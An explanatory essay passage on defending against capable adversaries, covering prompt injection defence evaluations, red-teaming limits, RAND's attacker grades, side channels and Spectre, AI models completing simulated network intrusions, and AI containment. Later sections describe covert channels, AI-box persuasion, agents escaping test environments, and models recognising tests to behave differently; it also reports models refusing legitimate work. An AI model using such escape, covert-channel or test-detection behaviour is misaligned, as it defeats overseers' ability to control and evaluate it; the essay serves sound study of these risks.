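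The benchmark's standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time against Progent. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording, meant to reassure the model that writes the rules, also made the other model less likely to obey it. The 2.6% figure may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. They used one small model and one handwritten attack, and they work for a company that builds security tools on this principle. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model per task.

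*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test. A program that learned from its failures made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, trying to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was a filter, written in ordinary program code, that checked each answer before the user saw it. It let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Known secrets are relatively easy for such a filter to catch because the defender knows what to look for. Writing code that recognises a misleading summary would be much harder.

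Limiting an assistant's actions leaves other problems. Suppose a user says, "Read this email and, if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar." The system has to use the email's content to choose an action. It can ask the user for approval, but people who have to approve requests all day stop reading them. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most defences can't support tasks in which the right action depends on what the model reads along the way.

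An attacker may also be able to do harm using only permitted actions, as the dishonest programmer did with the banks' secure processors. Narisetty and colleagues name this as the next attack to test.

### Whether prompt injection can be solved

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no such separation. It only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far.

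He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. He advises developers to assume that attackers can confuse the model and to limit the damage with safeguards that don't depend on it. For example, a model processing text from a stranger should have no more privileges than the stranger. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

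OpenAI has similarly called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted by Narisetty and colleagues). In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance for software developers, called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

Chen and colleagues don't think the problem is largely solved, although recent posts reporting substantial progress, including one from Anthropic, may have given readers that impression. One reason is that some of the models' resistance to attacks comes from refusing legitimate work. In one benchmark without attacks, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83%, and much of the difference came from unnecessary refusals. But they think their results weaken the claim that nobody can rely on a model to be secure. They recommend combining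 robust models with detectors and restricted environments.

### Reusing a test set

A test can lose its value even without an attacker. When developers repeatedly test a model on the same examples and change it in response to each score, they use earlier results to choose what to try next, as an adaptive attacker does.

Suppose a test set has n examples drawn at random, and someone wants to know what share of all such examples each of k models gets right. If they chose the k models before seeing any scores, the chance that any of the estimates is off by more than τ is at most

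2k · e^(−2nτ²)

A test set of 10,000 examples is large enough to test 10¹⁹ models with less than a 1% chance that any estimate is off by more than five percentage points. The number of models that can be tested this accurately grows exponentially with the number of examples.

A test set can reliably score far fewer submissions if they depend on earlier scores. Suppose each of the 10,000 examples has a yes-or-no answer, and a contestant who knows nothing submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. The best will score about 51.6%. The contestant then uses the scores for the first time, reversing the answers in every set that scored below 50% and submitting the majority vote of all 1,000. This scores about 60%, although it would still be right only half the time on new examples. With 10,000 sets of guesses, the vote would score about 79%.

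Exact scores can therefore become misleading after roughly n questions. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that a test set can answer about n² adaptive questions if its owner adds a little random noise to each answer. The noise hides the effect of individual examples, which makes it harder to tailor a model to them. Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman had proved in 2014 that every computationally practical method must fail after about n³ questions, and Thomas Steinke and Ullman lowered this limit to about n² the following year. Both proofs assume that one-way functions exist. With unlimited computing time, a test set could answer exponentially many adaptive questions.

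Ignoring constants, n² is 100 million for a test set of 10,000 examples but only 6,400 for a test set of 80. A good score on a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence if the designers tuned their defence to it over many rounds. Designers can hold some cases back until the end, collect new ones, or publish only rounded scores.

Real developers may do less damage than the contestant in the example, because they want a model that works. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers had reused for years. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, but those that did best on the old set generally did best on the new one too. Recht's team attributed the drop to slightly harder photographs, not to reuse of the old test set.

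Even with a fresh test set, developers learn only how a defence performs on average against attacks like those in the set. An adversary can still search for different kinds of attack.

### What a red team can show

A red team can prove that a defence has a weakness by breaking it, but the defence may still be weak if the red team fails. The 15,000 attacks that the filter stopped, for example, all came from one program. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be below 0.02% with 95% confidence, but a different attacker may have a much better chance.

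Nasr and colleagues tried both the automated search and the human contest on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search broke 20 of them, and at least one person broke each of the other nine. A team using only the search might have concluded that those nine were safe. The comparison favours people somewhat, since up to 500 of them worked on each problem and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one did better than the search and two did worse.

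The red team also needs to know what it is attacking. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers full details of the defence and making it easy for outsiders to try attacking it. The results are harder to interpret if the model can recognise when it is being tested and behave differently.

Scoring can also be wrong. Some benchmarks count an attack as successful if a certain word appears in the answer. When Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 answers by hand, they found that this rule had wrongly counted 67 as successes, often because the word was part of a longer one, such as "cat" in "indicate". Automated attackers can exploit such rules. In a study by Nasr and colleagues, one learned to get high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed little about the defence. The team therefore checked its successful attacks by hand.

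A single success rate also doesn't show how many tries the attacker had. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, on coding tasks. Attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates for ten and a hundred tries would be 38% and 99%. The slower rise suggests that some cases were much easier to break than others.

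An attacker may be able to practise elsewhere before attacking a system, so even if the system locks attackers out after ten failures, the figure for ten tries may understate the risk. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore includes attackers who perfect a web page against one AI agent and then use it on another, without practising on the second.

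## When the adversary is more capable than the defender

A red team finds only the weaknesses its members know how to look for, so a defence that survives it may still fail against a stronger attacker. Attackers can be stronger in several ways, and a measure that works against one kind of strength may be useless against another.

The lock with the four-digit code shows that speed, knowledge and planning are separate advantages. A burglar with a machine that turns the dials quickly can try more codes before morning. A second burglar, who knows that the dials click at the right digit, needs no machine because 40 tries are enough. A third takes a job as the owner's cleaner and waits until the code turns up on a scrap of paper. If the owner adds a fifth dial, the first burglar has ten times as much work, the second has at most ten more tries, and the third has no extra work.

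Greater numbers are another advantage an adversary can have. A hundred burglars can try a hundred houses on the same night, when the police have only three cars. They can't open a single lock any faster than one burglar can, though, because only one person can turn the dials at a time.

How much speed helps an attacker depends on how fast the defender reacts. If a guard arrives ten minutes after the alarm, working twice as fast lets a burglar who needs 15 minutes get away but doesn't help one who needs an hour.

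### RAND's grades of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, puts all these advantages on one scale. The weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's restrictions. The report defines five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a comparable operation.

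| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from various professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
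| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

Each grade has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation. To work out what each level requires, RAND listed 38 methods of attack, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and military takeover. It then used interviews with 32 experts to score how feasible each method was for each grade. A system at a given level has to defend against every method feasible for that grade of attacker. Eight methods were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried only about criminals could ignore them.

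This is an ordinary threat model, except that it has five levels instead of one. RAND acknowledged that a single scale is a simplification. This is evident at OC3, which includes both disgruntled employees and criminal gangs. An employee has much less money and skill than a gang but may already have access to the weights. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes about the same investment, though the measures differ.

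The required number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may know of many secret flaws at once. Extra layers help much less when the attacker can easily get past each one. An attacker who gets past each layer with probability 0.5 would get through all eight 0.4% of the time. A more capable attacker who gets past each layer with probability 0.9 would get through all eight 43% of the time, and the defender would need 53 layers to bring that back down to 0.4%.

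RAND also warned against judging a system's security by what it would cost to break in. A flaw in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has one can use it repeatedly. If it uses the flaw in 50 operations, the cost is $10,000 per operation. To apply Gaynor's test of whether an undetected break-in costs more than the assets are worth, the defender therefore needs to know the cost to the particular attacker, and usually doesn't.

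The experts agreed fairly well about SL1 and SL2 and much less about the top levels. Some thought the measures in SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Little public evidence exists to settle this. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced attacks they knew of had never become public. The grading is therefore least certain where attackers most outmatch defenders. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to turn that level into requirements for data centres.

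Capable attackers don't always need advanced methods. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same five grades to the theft of research ideas. Its experts rated several methods as feasible even for OC1, including using exposed passwords and badly configured systems, which both rely on the defender's mistakes.

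### Time and power as leaks

RAND assumed that there are methods its experts had never heard of, and its list can't include them. The characteristic danger of a more capable opponent is that the defender may block every attack in the threat model and still lose to one that uses something the model leaves out.

Cryptographic devices provide the clearest examples. Many of them raise a number x to a secret power d. The usual method goes through the binary digits of d, squaring the running result at each digit and also multiplying it by x when the digit is 1. The mathematical description covers only the input and output, but a real device also takes time, which depends on the digits of d and slightly on the numbers it multiplies.

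An attacker who knows the inputs can use this to find the digits in order. The attacker records how long the device takes on thousands of inputs and guesses the next digit. For each input, they calculate how long that step would take if the guess were right, and subtract the result from the recorded time. Suppose each of the w remaining steps adds an independent variance of v to the times and measurement error adds e. The variance of what is left is then

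right guess: e + (w − 1)v

wrong guess: e + (w + 1)v

A right guess removes one source of variation and a wrong guess adds one, so with enough measurements the attacker can tell which guesses are right. A power with 256 binary digits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, but this attacker can work out the digits one at a time, as with the clicking dials.

*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed that timing measurements could reveal the secret keys of several widely used systems. The attack took little computing and often required only known ciphertexts. The mathematical problem behind Diffie–Hellman remained as hard as before, but the attacker did not have to solve it.

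Three years later, Kocher and two colleagues published a similar attack that measures a device's power consumption. On some smart cards, multiplying uses power in a visibly different pattern from squaring, so a single recording may reveal the key digit by digit. On others the differences are too small to see, but an attacker can find them by averaging many recordings.

One common defence, called blinding, uses the same property of RSA that Bleichenbacher's attack exploited. Before decrypting, the device picks a random number s and multiplies the ciphertext by sᵉ. After decrypting, it divides the result by s to get the message. An attacker who doesn't know s can't calculate how long each step should take. Designers can also make the device go through the same steps whatever the key is, though this slows it down.

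### Spectre

Modern processors save time by guessing. When a program checks whether a requested position lies inside a list, the processor may have to wait for the data the check needs. Meanwhile, it continues as if the position were inside the list, and it discards the results if that turns out to be wrong. *Spectre Attacks* (2018), which Kocher co-wrote, showed that this discarded work can still reveal secrets.

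In one version of the attack, the attacker first makes many valid requests, so that the processor starts to predict that requests will be valid. The attacker then requests a position far outside the list, where a secret byte is stored. The processor reads the byte and uses it to fetch one of 256 entries in a table, then finds that the prediction was wrong and discards the result. But the fetched entry stays in the cache, the processor's fast memory. The attacker times access to each of the 256 entries, and the fastest one reveals the value of the byte. The researchers used this kind of attack to read the entire memory of a test program. They also found that JavaScript code, which any web page can contain, could get around the browser's sandbox.

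Suppose someone had proved that the program never gives out anything from beyond the end of its list. The proof would still be valid for its model of the processor, in which discarded work leaves no trace, but it wouldn't apply to the real processor. Processors had worked by guessing for about two decades before 2018, so an attacker who had thought of Spectre earlier could have used it against programs whose owners had good reason to think they were correct.

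Researchers responded by extending their formal models to include the processor's guesses and the traces those guesses leave in the cache. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences against Spectre, discusses such models. In some, the attacker decides how each guess turns out, so a proof doesn't depend on how a particular processor makes its predictions. A proof in such a model rules out more attacks than before, but only attacks that use the kinds of leak researchers thought to include.

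### A weak defender with a long key

Cryptography also provides the best evidence that a weak defender can hold off a much stronger opponent. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values, and an opponent who tries them one by one will need half of them on average. At 10¹⁸ guesses a second, this takes

2¹²⁷ / 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁰ seconds ≈ 5 × 10¹² years

which is nearly 400 times the age of the universe. The defender can choose such a key by tossing a coin 128 times and can encrypt a letter with it on a cheap phone in a fraction of a second.

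The amount of work an attack requires is its *work factor*. In an exhaustive search, which tries every possible key, each extra bit of key doubles the work factor, so the defender can offset a millionfold increase in an opponent's speed by adding 20 bits. AES, the most widely used cipher, repeats its basic operation 10 times with a 128-bit key and 14 times with a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore requires about 40% more computing from the defender, while multiplying the work of an exhaustive search by 3.4 × 10³⁸.

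A large work factor protects against an adversary with more computing power, speed or numbers, but one who knows a better method of attack can reduce it. A large quantum computer could search for a 128-bit key in roughly 2⁶⁴ steps, which would take about 585 years at a billion steps a second. Using a 256-bit key would restore the original margin. Diffie–Hellman and RSA would be much more vulnerable, because a known quantum method quickly solves the problems they depend on, and moderately longer keys would not help. Designers have therefore started to replace them with methods based on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly on any computer.

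### Which systems meet the conditions

The defender's advantage depends on four conditions. The defender must have a secret that the opponent lacks, and the opponent must be unable to read the message without either that secret or the solution to a hard problem. The interface must be narrow enough that its answers don't reveal the secret. The implementation must also be correct, including in details that the designer's model may omit, such as timing.

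An encrypted backup disk in a warehouse comes close to meeting all of them, if its owner chose the key at random and keeps it elsewhere. A thief can have the disk for a century and still learn little beyond its size. If the owner instead uses a password of eight lowercase letters, an opponent who makes 10¹⁸ guesses a second can try all 2 × 10¹¹ possibilities in less than a microsecond. An encrypted laptop that is stolen while switched on may also fail, because the key is in its memory.

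The banks' secure processors had good secrets and strong ciphers, but their interface was too wide to protect the PINs. An ordinary office network is even further from the ideal, because hundreds of people have passwords to it and dozens of programs accept messages from outside. An intruder who finds a single flaw may not have to solve any hard problem.

AI model weights fall in between. A company can store them in encrypted form, but it has to decrypt them to answer its users. At SL4, RAND therefore recommends hardware that limits how much data can leave the machines holding the weights. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. If data can leave only through a link that carries 10 kilobytes a second, stealing one terabyte takes more than three years, however clever the thief is. But 10,000 people reading answers at once, at 400 bytes a second each, need a link that carries 4 megabytes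 a second. A thief who took over that entire link could steal a terabyte in about three days.

This may explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about the measure. Some considered it extremely useful and easy to combine with normal operation, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. How useful and disruptive it is depends largely on how much legitimate traffic the company has to let through.

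Rate limits do little to protect research ideas, because an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who studied such ideas, instead recommend compartmentalisation, so that no one person knows everything. At the highest level, nobody would work in more than one of the top compartments, and the measures also include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Against the strongest attackers, protecting a secret that people need for their daily work disrupts that work far more than protecting a cipher key does.

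### The seL4 kernel

Correct implementation is the hardest of the four conditions to check by testing, since a stronger attacker may find flaws the testers missed. One alternative is to prove mathematically that a program does exactly what its specification describes. The best-known program with such a proof is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access). Its design follows Anderson's advice to shrink the trusted computing base.

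The original kernel had 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it. The group proved that 7,500 of the C lines always behave as the specification requires. The proof did not cover the assembly code or the other 1,200 lines of C, which start the machine up.

The proof has about 200,000 lines, or 27 for every line of verified code. People wrote it and a computer checked every step. If the assumptions hold, no attacker can crash the kernel through the verified code, whatever their skill, speed or budget. The proof also rules out whole classes of error, such as the buffer overflows in Anderson's example.

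Designing, building and verifying the seL4 kernel took about 25 person-years. At the same rate, a system of 10 million lines would take about 29,000 person-years. That estimate could be too high, because the original figure includes research and tools that later projects could reuse, or too low, because larger programs tend to have more interactions to reason about. Engineers instead run large unverified programs on top of seL4 and rely on it to keep them apart. An attacker who exploits a flaw in one program then gets only what that program was allowed to access.

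The original article, *seL4*, assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code are all correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later proved that the binary code the processor runs matches the C code, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted. They also proved that the kernel enforces its rules on which program may access what. On some types of processor, however, the proofs still do not extend to the binary code, as seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains.

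That page argues that a list of assumptions is valuable in itself, because people then have to check only a few points instead of many thousands of lines of code. The same list helps an attacker decide where to look. For example, the proofs don't cover timing, so a program might still learn another program's secret through the cache, as in Spectre. Trustworthy Systems also cautions that users may expect the kernel to have properties that nobody has proved. If an administrator mistakenly allows a program to read the payroll, a correct kernel will still let it.

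### Chess with a piece missing

In cryptography the defender can do all the thinking beforehand, but many other defenders have to make decisions during the attack. Chess gives some idea of how large an advantage they would need against a better planner. The best programs easily beat any human from the normal starting position, so some matches give the human *knight odds*, in which the program starts without one of its knights. A knight is worth about three pawns, and between two equally strong grandmasters that advantage would normally decide the game.

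For years an extra knight was enough against programs too. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the program Komodo Dragon won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 over three matches against grandmasters in which it started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's developers then trained a version of their own program specially for games with this handicap. In an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes a side and 10 extra seconds a move, it won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2.

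If a player scores a share s of the available points, counting a draw as half a point, the corresponding difference in chess ratings is

difference = 400 · log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

Komodo Dragon scored 33%, which corresponds to playing 120 rating points below its opponents, even though it was much the stronger player. Leela scored 83%, which corresponds to playing 280 points above Lenderman. These figures are rough because the matches were short and the opponents differed. But the human started with the same advantage in every match, and that advantage was no longer enough once a program had learned to play against it.

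Awonder Liang, another grandmaster, rated 2687, did better. The forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* described him as the highest-rated player on record to accept knight odds from a program. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that he won 1 game, drew 7 and lost 6. All six losses came in the ten games with only three minutes a side and two extra seconds a move. He won one of the other four and drew three. The developers concluded that even strong players need longer time limits to stay competitive. A defender may similarly gain as much from slowing an attack as from additional resources.

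An extra knight is a large advantage in chess, but it leaves a complicated game in which a better planner has many chances to set problems. The endgame of king and rook against a lone king is much simpler. A careful amateur who has the move can force checkmate within 16 moves against any opponent, because the lone king has so few options that the amateur can learn the answer to each. So the size of an advantage matters less than whether the defender can use it to reach a position where the opponent's skill makes no difference. Long cryptographic keys and small verified kernels do this for parts of a computer system.

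Chess is also easier for the defender than security in one respect, because both players see the whole board and know every legal move. The program can't exploit anything outside the game, so it can win only by planning better.

### AI models against simulated networks

AI models are now good enough at cyberattacks that governments measure this ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs.

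A month later, a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 runs. With only ten runs, chance could explain the rise from three to six, but it is a less likely explanation for the first completion of Cooling Tower. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. The results therefore show that it could plan and carry out a long attack, but not that it could break into a network or evade defenders.

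AISI then built harder ranges. In December it reported on Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate machine for administrators, and software that looks for attacks on individual computers. Unlike the earlier networks, it has no planted route for the attacker to find.

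AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one more run cut short by a technical fault. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the true success rate on this network were below about 78%.

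The models had to obtain an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, from the research part of the network, without instructions on how to do it. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

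These costs don't fit RAND's scale well. By time and budget, a $168 run belongs in OC1 with the hobbyists, though few hobbyists could do the same work. RAND defined the grades by comparing operations with human teams, so a cheap AI operation can still count as OC3 or higher if its results are comparable. But a defender can no longer assume that an attacker with $1,000 has only an amateur's skills. An attacker could also afford many runs, since a hundred would cost less than $17,000.

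The results have substantial limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, which would normally make them refuse such work. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, so the test didn't measure whether a model would give itself away. A standard Windows password protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. However, AISI thought that larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the models' results.

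Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports that he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Most of his advice was familiar, such as disconnecting systems that don't need internet access, but he wanted organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

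The models also started further inside the network than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let them send messages that appeared to come from inside, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. They still had no passwords, but the test didn't measure whether they could have reached those machines without this error. AISI plans to fix the router's configuration and to test attacks from both outside and inside the network.

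## Containing an AI system: how far the argument carries over

The models that took over AISI's simulated networks attacked somebody else's defences because the test required it. In *containment*, the AI system is inside the defence, and its operators try to keep it from affecting anything except through channels they allow. The argument about burglars and codebreakers applies to such a system only as far as it resembles an adversary.

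### The argument and its premises

A system has a goal, in the sense that matters here, if it chooses actions by how well they bring about some result. It need not feel anything or dislike anyone. The case for treating an AI system as an adversary then goes as follows:

1. The system has goals that conflict with its developers' goals.
2. The developers' safeguards stand in the way, so the system has reason to look for gaps in them.
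3. It is capable of finding gaps.
4. It has information about the safeguards and can adjust its behaviour to them.
5. Safeguards that the developers tested only against fixed failures may therefore not hold.

Step 2 nearly follows from what a goal is, though a system with a modest goal may have nothing to gain from exploiting a gap. Step 5 follows from the other steps and from results such as those for the twelve language-model defences, most of which stopped old attacks but failed against new ones.

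Steps 1, 3 and 4 are empirical. AISI's tests support step 3 for small networks that nobody was watching. Step 4 is plausible because models learn from enormous amounts of text, including published descriptions of safeguards. Step 1 is the least certain. AI agents got out of test environments in 2026, but an agent can do that while carrying out a task somebody gave it.

*Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018) treats containment as following logically from the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, could act against human interests. The word "could" makes this a weaker premise than step 1. A developer who thinks a conflict of goals is merely possible may still want containment, just as a bank checks its cashiers' tills although most cashiers are honest.

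The conflict may also start from a harmless goal. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a very capable system whose only aim is a high score in Super Mario. Players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code, which makes it possible to set the score to the largest number its field can hold, 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion. The software that passes the score to the AI system may store it in a wider field, so the system could get an even higher score by breaking into that software. By then it would be running code on a server and might discover the internet, where other copies of the game have low scores. The example assumes that the system's goal is the number itself, but it involves no hostility.

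### From leaky programs to AI boxes

Computer scientists were studying containment long before there were AI systems to contain. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data, such as a tax program on their own accounts. The customer wants the result but doesn't want the program to pass the figures to the program's owner.

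The program can still leak data when its files and messages are blocked. Its owner has to receive a bill, and if the bill can be any of 1,000 amounts, it can carry about 10 bits. File locks can carry more. If the operating system refuses to open a file that another program is using, the tax program can hold a file open to send a 1 and leave it closed to send a 0, while a second program belonging to the owner keeps trying to open it. In Lampson's version, two more files serve as clock signals to keep the programs in step. At one bit a second, the programs could pass 10,800 bytes a day, or several pages of text. A program can also signal by varying how heavily it loads the machine. Lampson called this a *covert channel* because nobody intended the load to carry information.

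Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson considered it impractical. He proposed instead that the program could call other programs only if they were trusted or equally confined, and that the customer would fix in advance what went into the bill and the covert channels. The operating system would enforce this, for instance by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity. A customer who could tolerate a small leak could cap its rate instead. According to Purdue University's lecture slides, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that channels other than covert ones could be closed with few drawbacks, but that closing covert channels seemed to slow a system unreasonably.

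All this requires a list of the channels. Lampson doubted there was any rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system, and Spectre later confirmed his doubt.

The tax program needs an outside accomplice who can decode its signals. An AI system may not need one, because its operators read its output themselves and can act on it. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an "Oracle AI", which does nothing except answer questions, and finds that controlling even such a limited system presents considerable challenges.

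Shorter answers leave less room for manipulation. The answers to ten multiple-choice questions with four options each carry only 20 bits in total, too few for a persuasive speech or a working program. But even a one-bit answer can be dangerous. A wrong answer to "Is this drug safe?" could kill thousands of people if the operators can't check it.

Babcock and colleagues considered a container in which developers could experiment on an AI system they did not yet understand. The container must block unintended communication channels, including radio interference and deleted files left on a disk. It must also keep the system from altering its own logs, so that a programmer who inspects the system sees the actual computation. It needs tripwires that shut the system down when it enters parts of the computer it should not access. Developers must be able to repeat a run exactly, restore the hardware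 afterwards and keep simultaneous experiments from communicating.

An *air gap*, which means keeping the computer off every network, meets only part of the first requirement. It doesn't protect the logs, and developers may create their own connections to get around technical problems. Babcock and colleagues therefore proposed several layers with overlapping protections, so that a system that broke through one could be detected before it got through the next. They found in 2016 that no available software met all the requirements. They wanted such software because developers learn whether a system is dangerous mainly by testing it, and testing a dangerous system may itself be dangerous.

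The people who run the container can also be its weak point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about the risks of advanced AI, played a contained AI in text conversations and persuaded some of his opponents to let him out, although they stood to lose money. Others repeated the result. Only a handful of these conversations took place and Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret, so the results show that such persuasion is possible but not how often it would work.

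### An insider that the defender can copy

An outside attacker has to get in, but a contained AI system, like a disgruntled employee, starts inside with whatever access its work requires. Operators can refuse a stranger's message, but they run the AI system to use its output. If it writes software, they have to install code whose flaws they may not be able to find. The interface between the system and its operators is therefore much wider than the one that lets a weak defender hold off a strong opponent with a cipher.

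The system may also be faster than its overseers, know more or plan better. They may be unable to follow its reasoning, and if it produces in an hour what takes a reviewer a week to read, they can check only a sample. A company may run thousands of copies at once, all with the same weights, so a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest, and a copy assigned to check another's work may miss the same errors.

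In other respects, however, the defender is far better off than a bank facing burglars. The developer decides what the system can reach and can switch it off. The developer also trains the system and can retrain it if it behaves badly, while a bank has no way to adjust a burglar's aims.

Resetting an AI system to the same state after every attempt deprives it of what it has learned. Layers of defence protect far less against an attacker who can defeat them one at a time, as Lohn's example showed, and a system that is reset after each attempt can't do that. This works only if nothing from the attempt survives the reset. A note left in a shared folder would preserve some progress, and if the developer keeps training the system on the results of its attempts, the training may carry the lessons forward. Lampson's rule that a confined program must be memoryless and Babcock and colleagues' demand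 for a secure reset both address this problem.

Copying makes rare behaviour easier to find. Suppose a system would misuse an unlocked door once in 1,000 opportunities. The developer can offer 3,000 such opportunities to identical copies in a simulation, and will see at least one misuse with probability

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The developer can also read every weight and intermediate result in the system. Researchers understand only part of what these numbers do, but even partial understanding gives the developer some information of a kind that a locksmith can't get from a burglar's brain.

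Whether these advantages outweigh the system's depends largely on how capable it is and how much access its work requires. The results of the 3,000 trials also apply outside the simulation only if the copies would behave the same way there.

### Tests that the subject can recognise

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that about 480,000 Volkswagen diesel cars in the United States had software that detected official emissions tests. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory, a car runs on rollers and nobody steers it. The software switched the emissions controls fully on when the readings matched a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit.

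The laboratory tests were accurate, and repeating them would have given the same result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by using portable instruments to measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, while a car from another maker generally stayed within it.

The effect on a test is easy to calculate. Suppose a system misbehaves with probability m when it takes its situation for real use, and never when it takes it for a test. It recognises a test with probability r, and mistakes real use for a test with probability f. Then

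rate in tests = m(1 − r)

rate in real use = m(1 − f)

If m is 10%, r is 90% and f is 10%, the system misbehaves in 1% of tests and 9% of real cases. Running more tests would only give a more precise estimate of the 1%. The developer can lower r by making tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real use. The developer can also raise f. If real work looked so much like a test that the system mistook it for one 90% of the time, it would misbehave in only 1% of real cases too.

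Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. They scored the answers by how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

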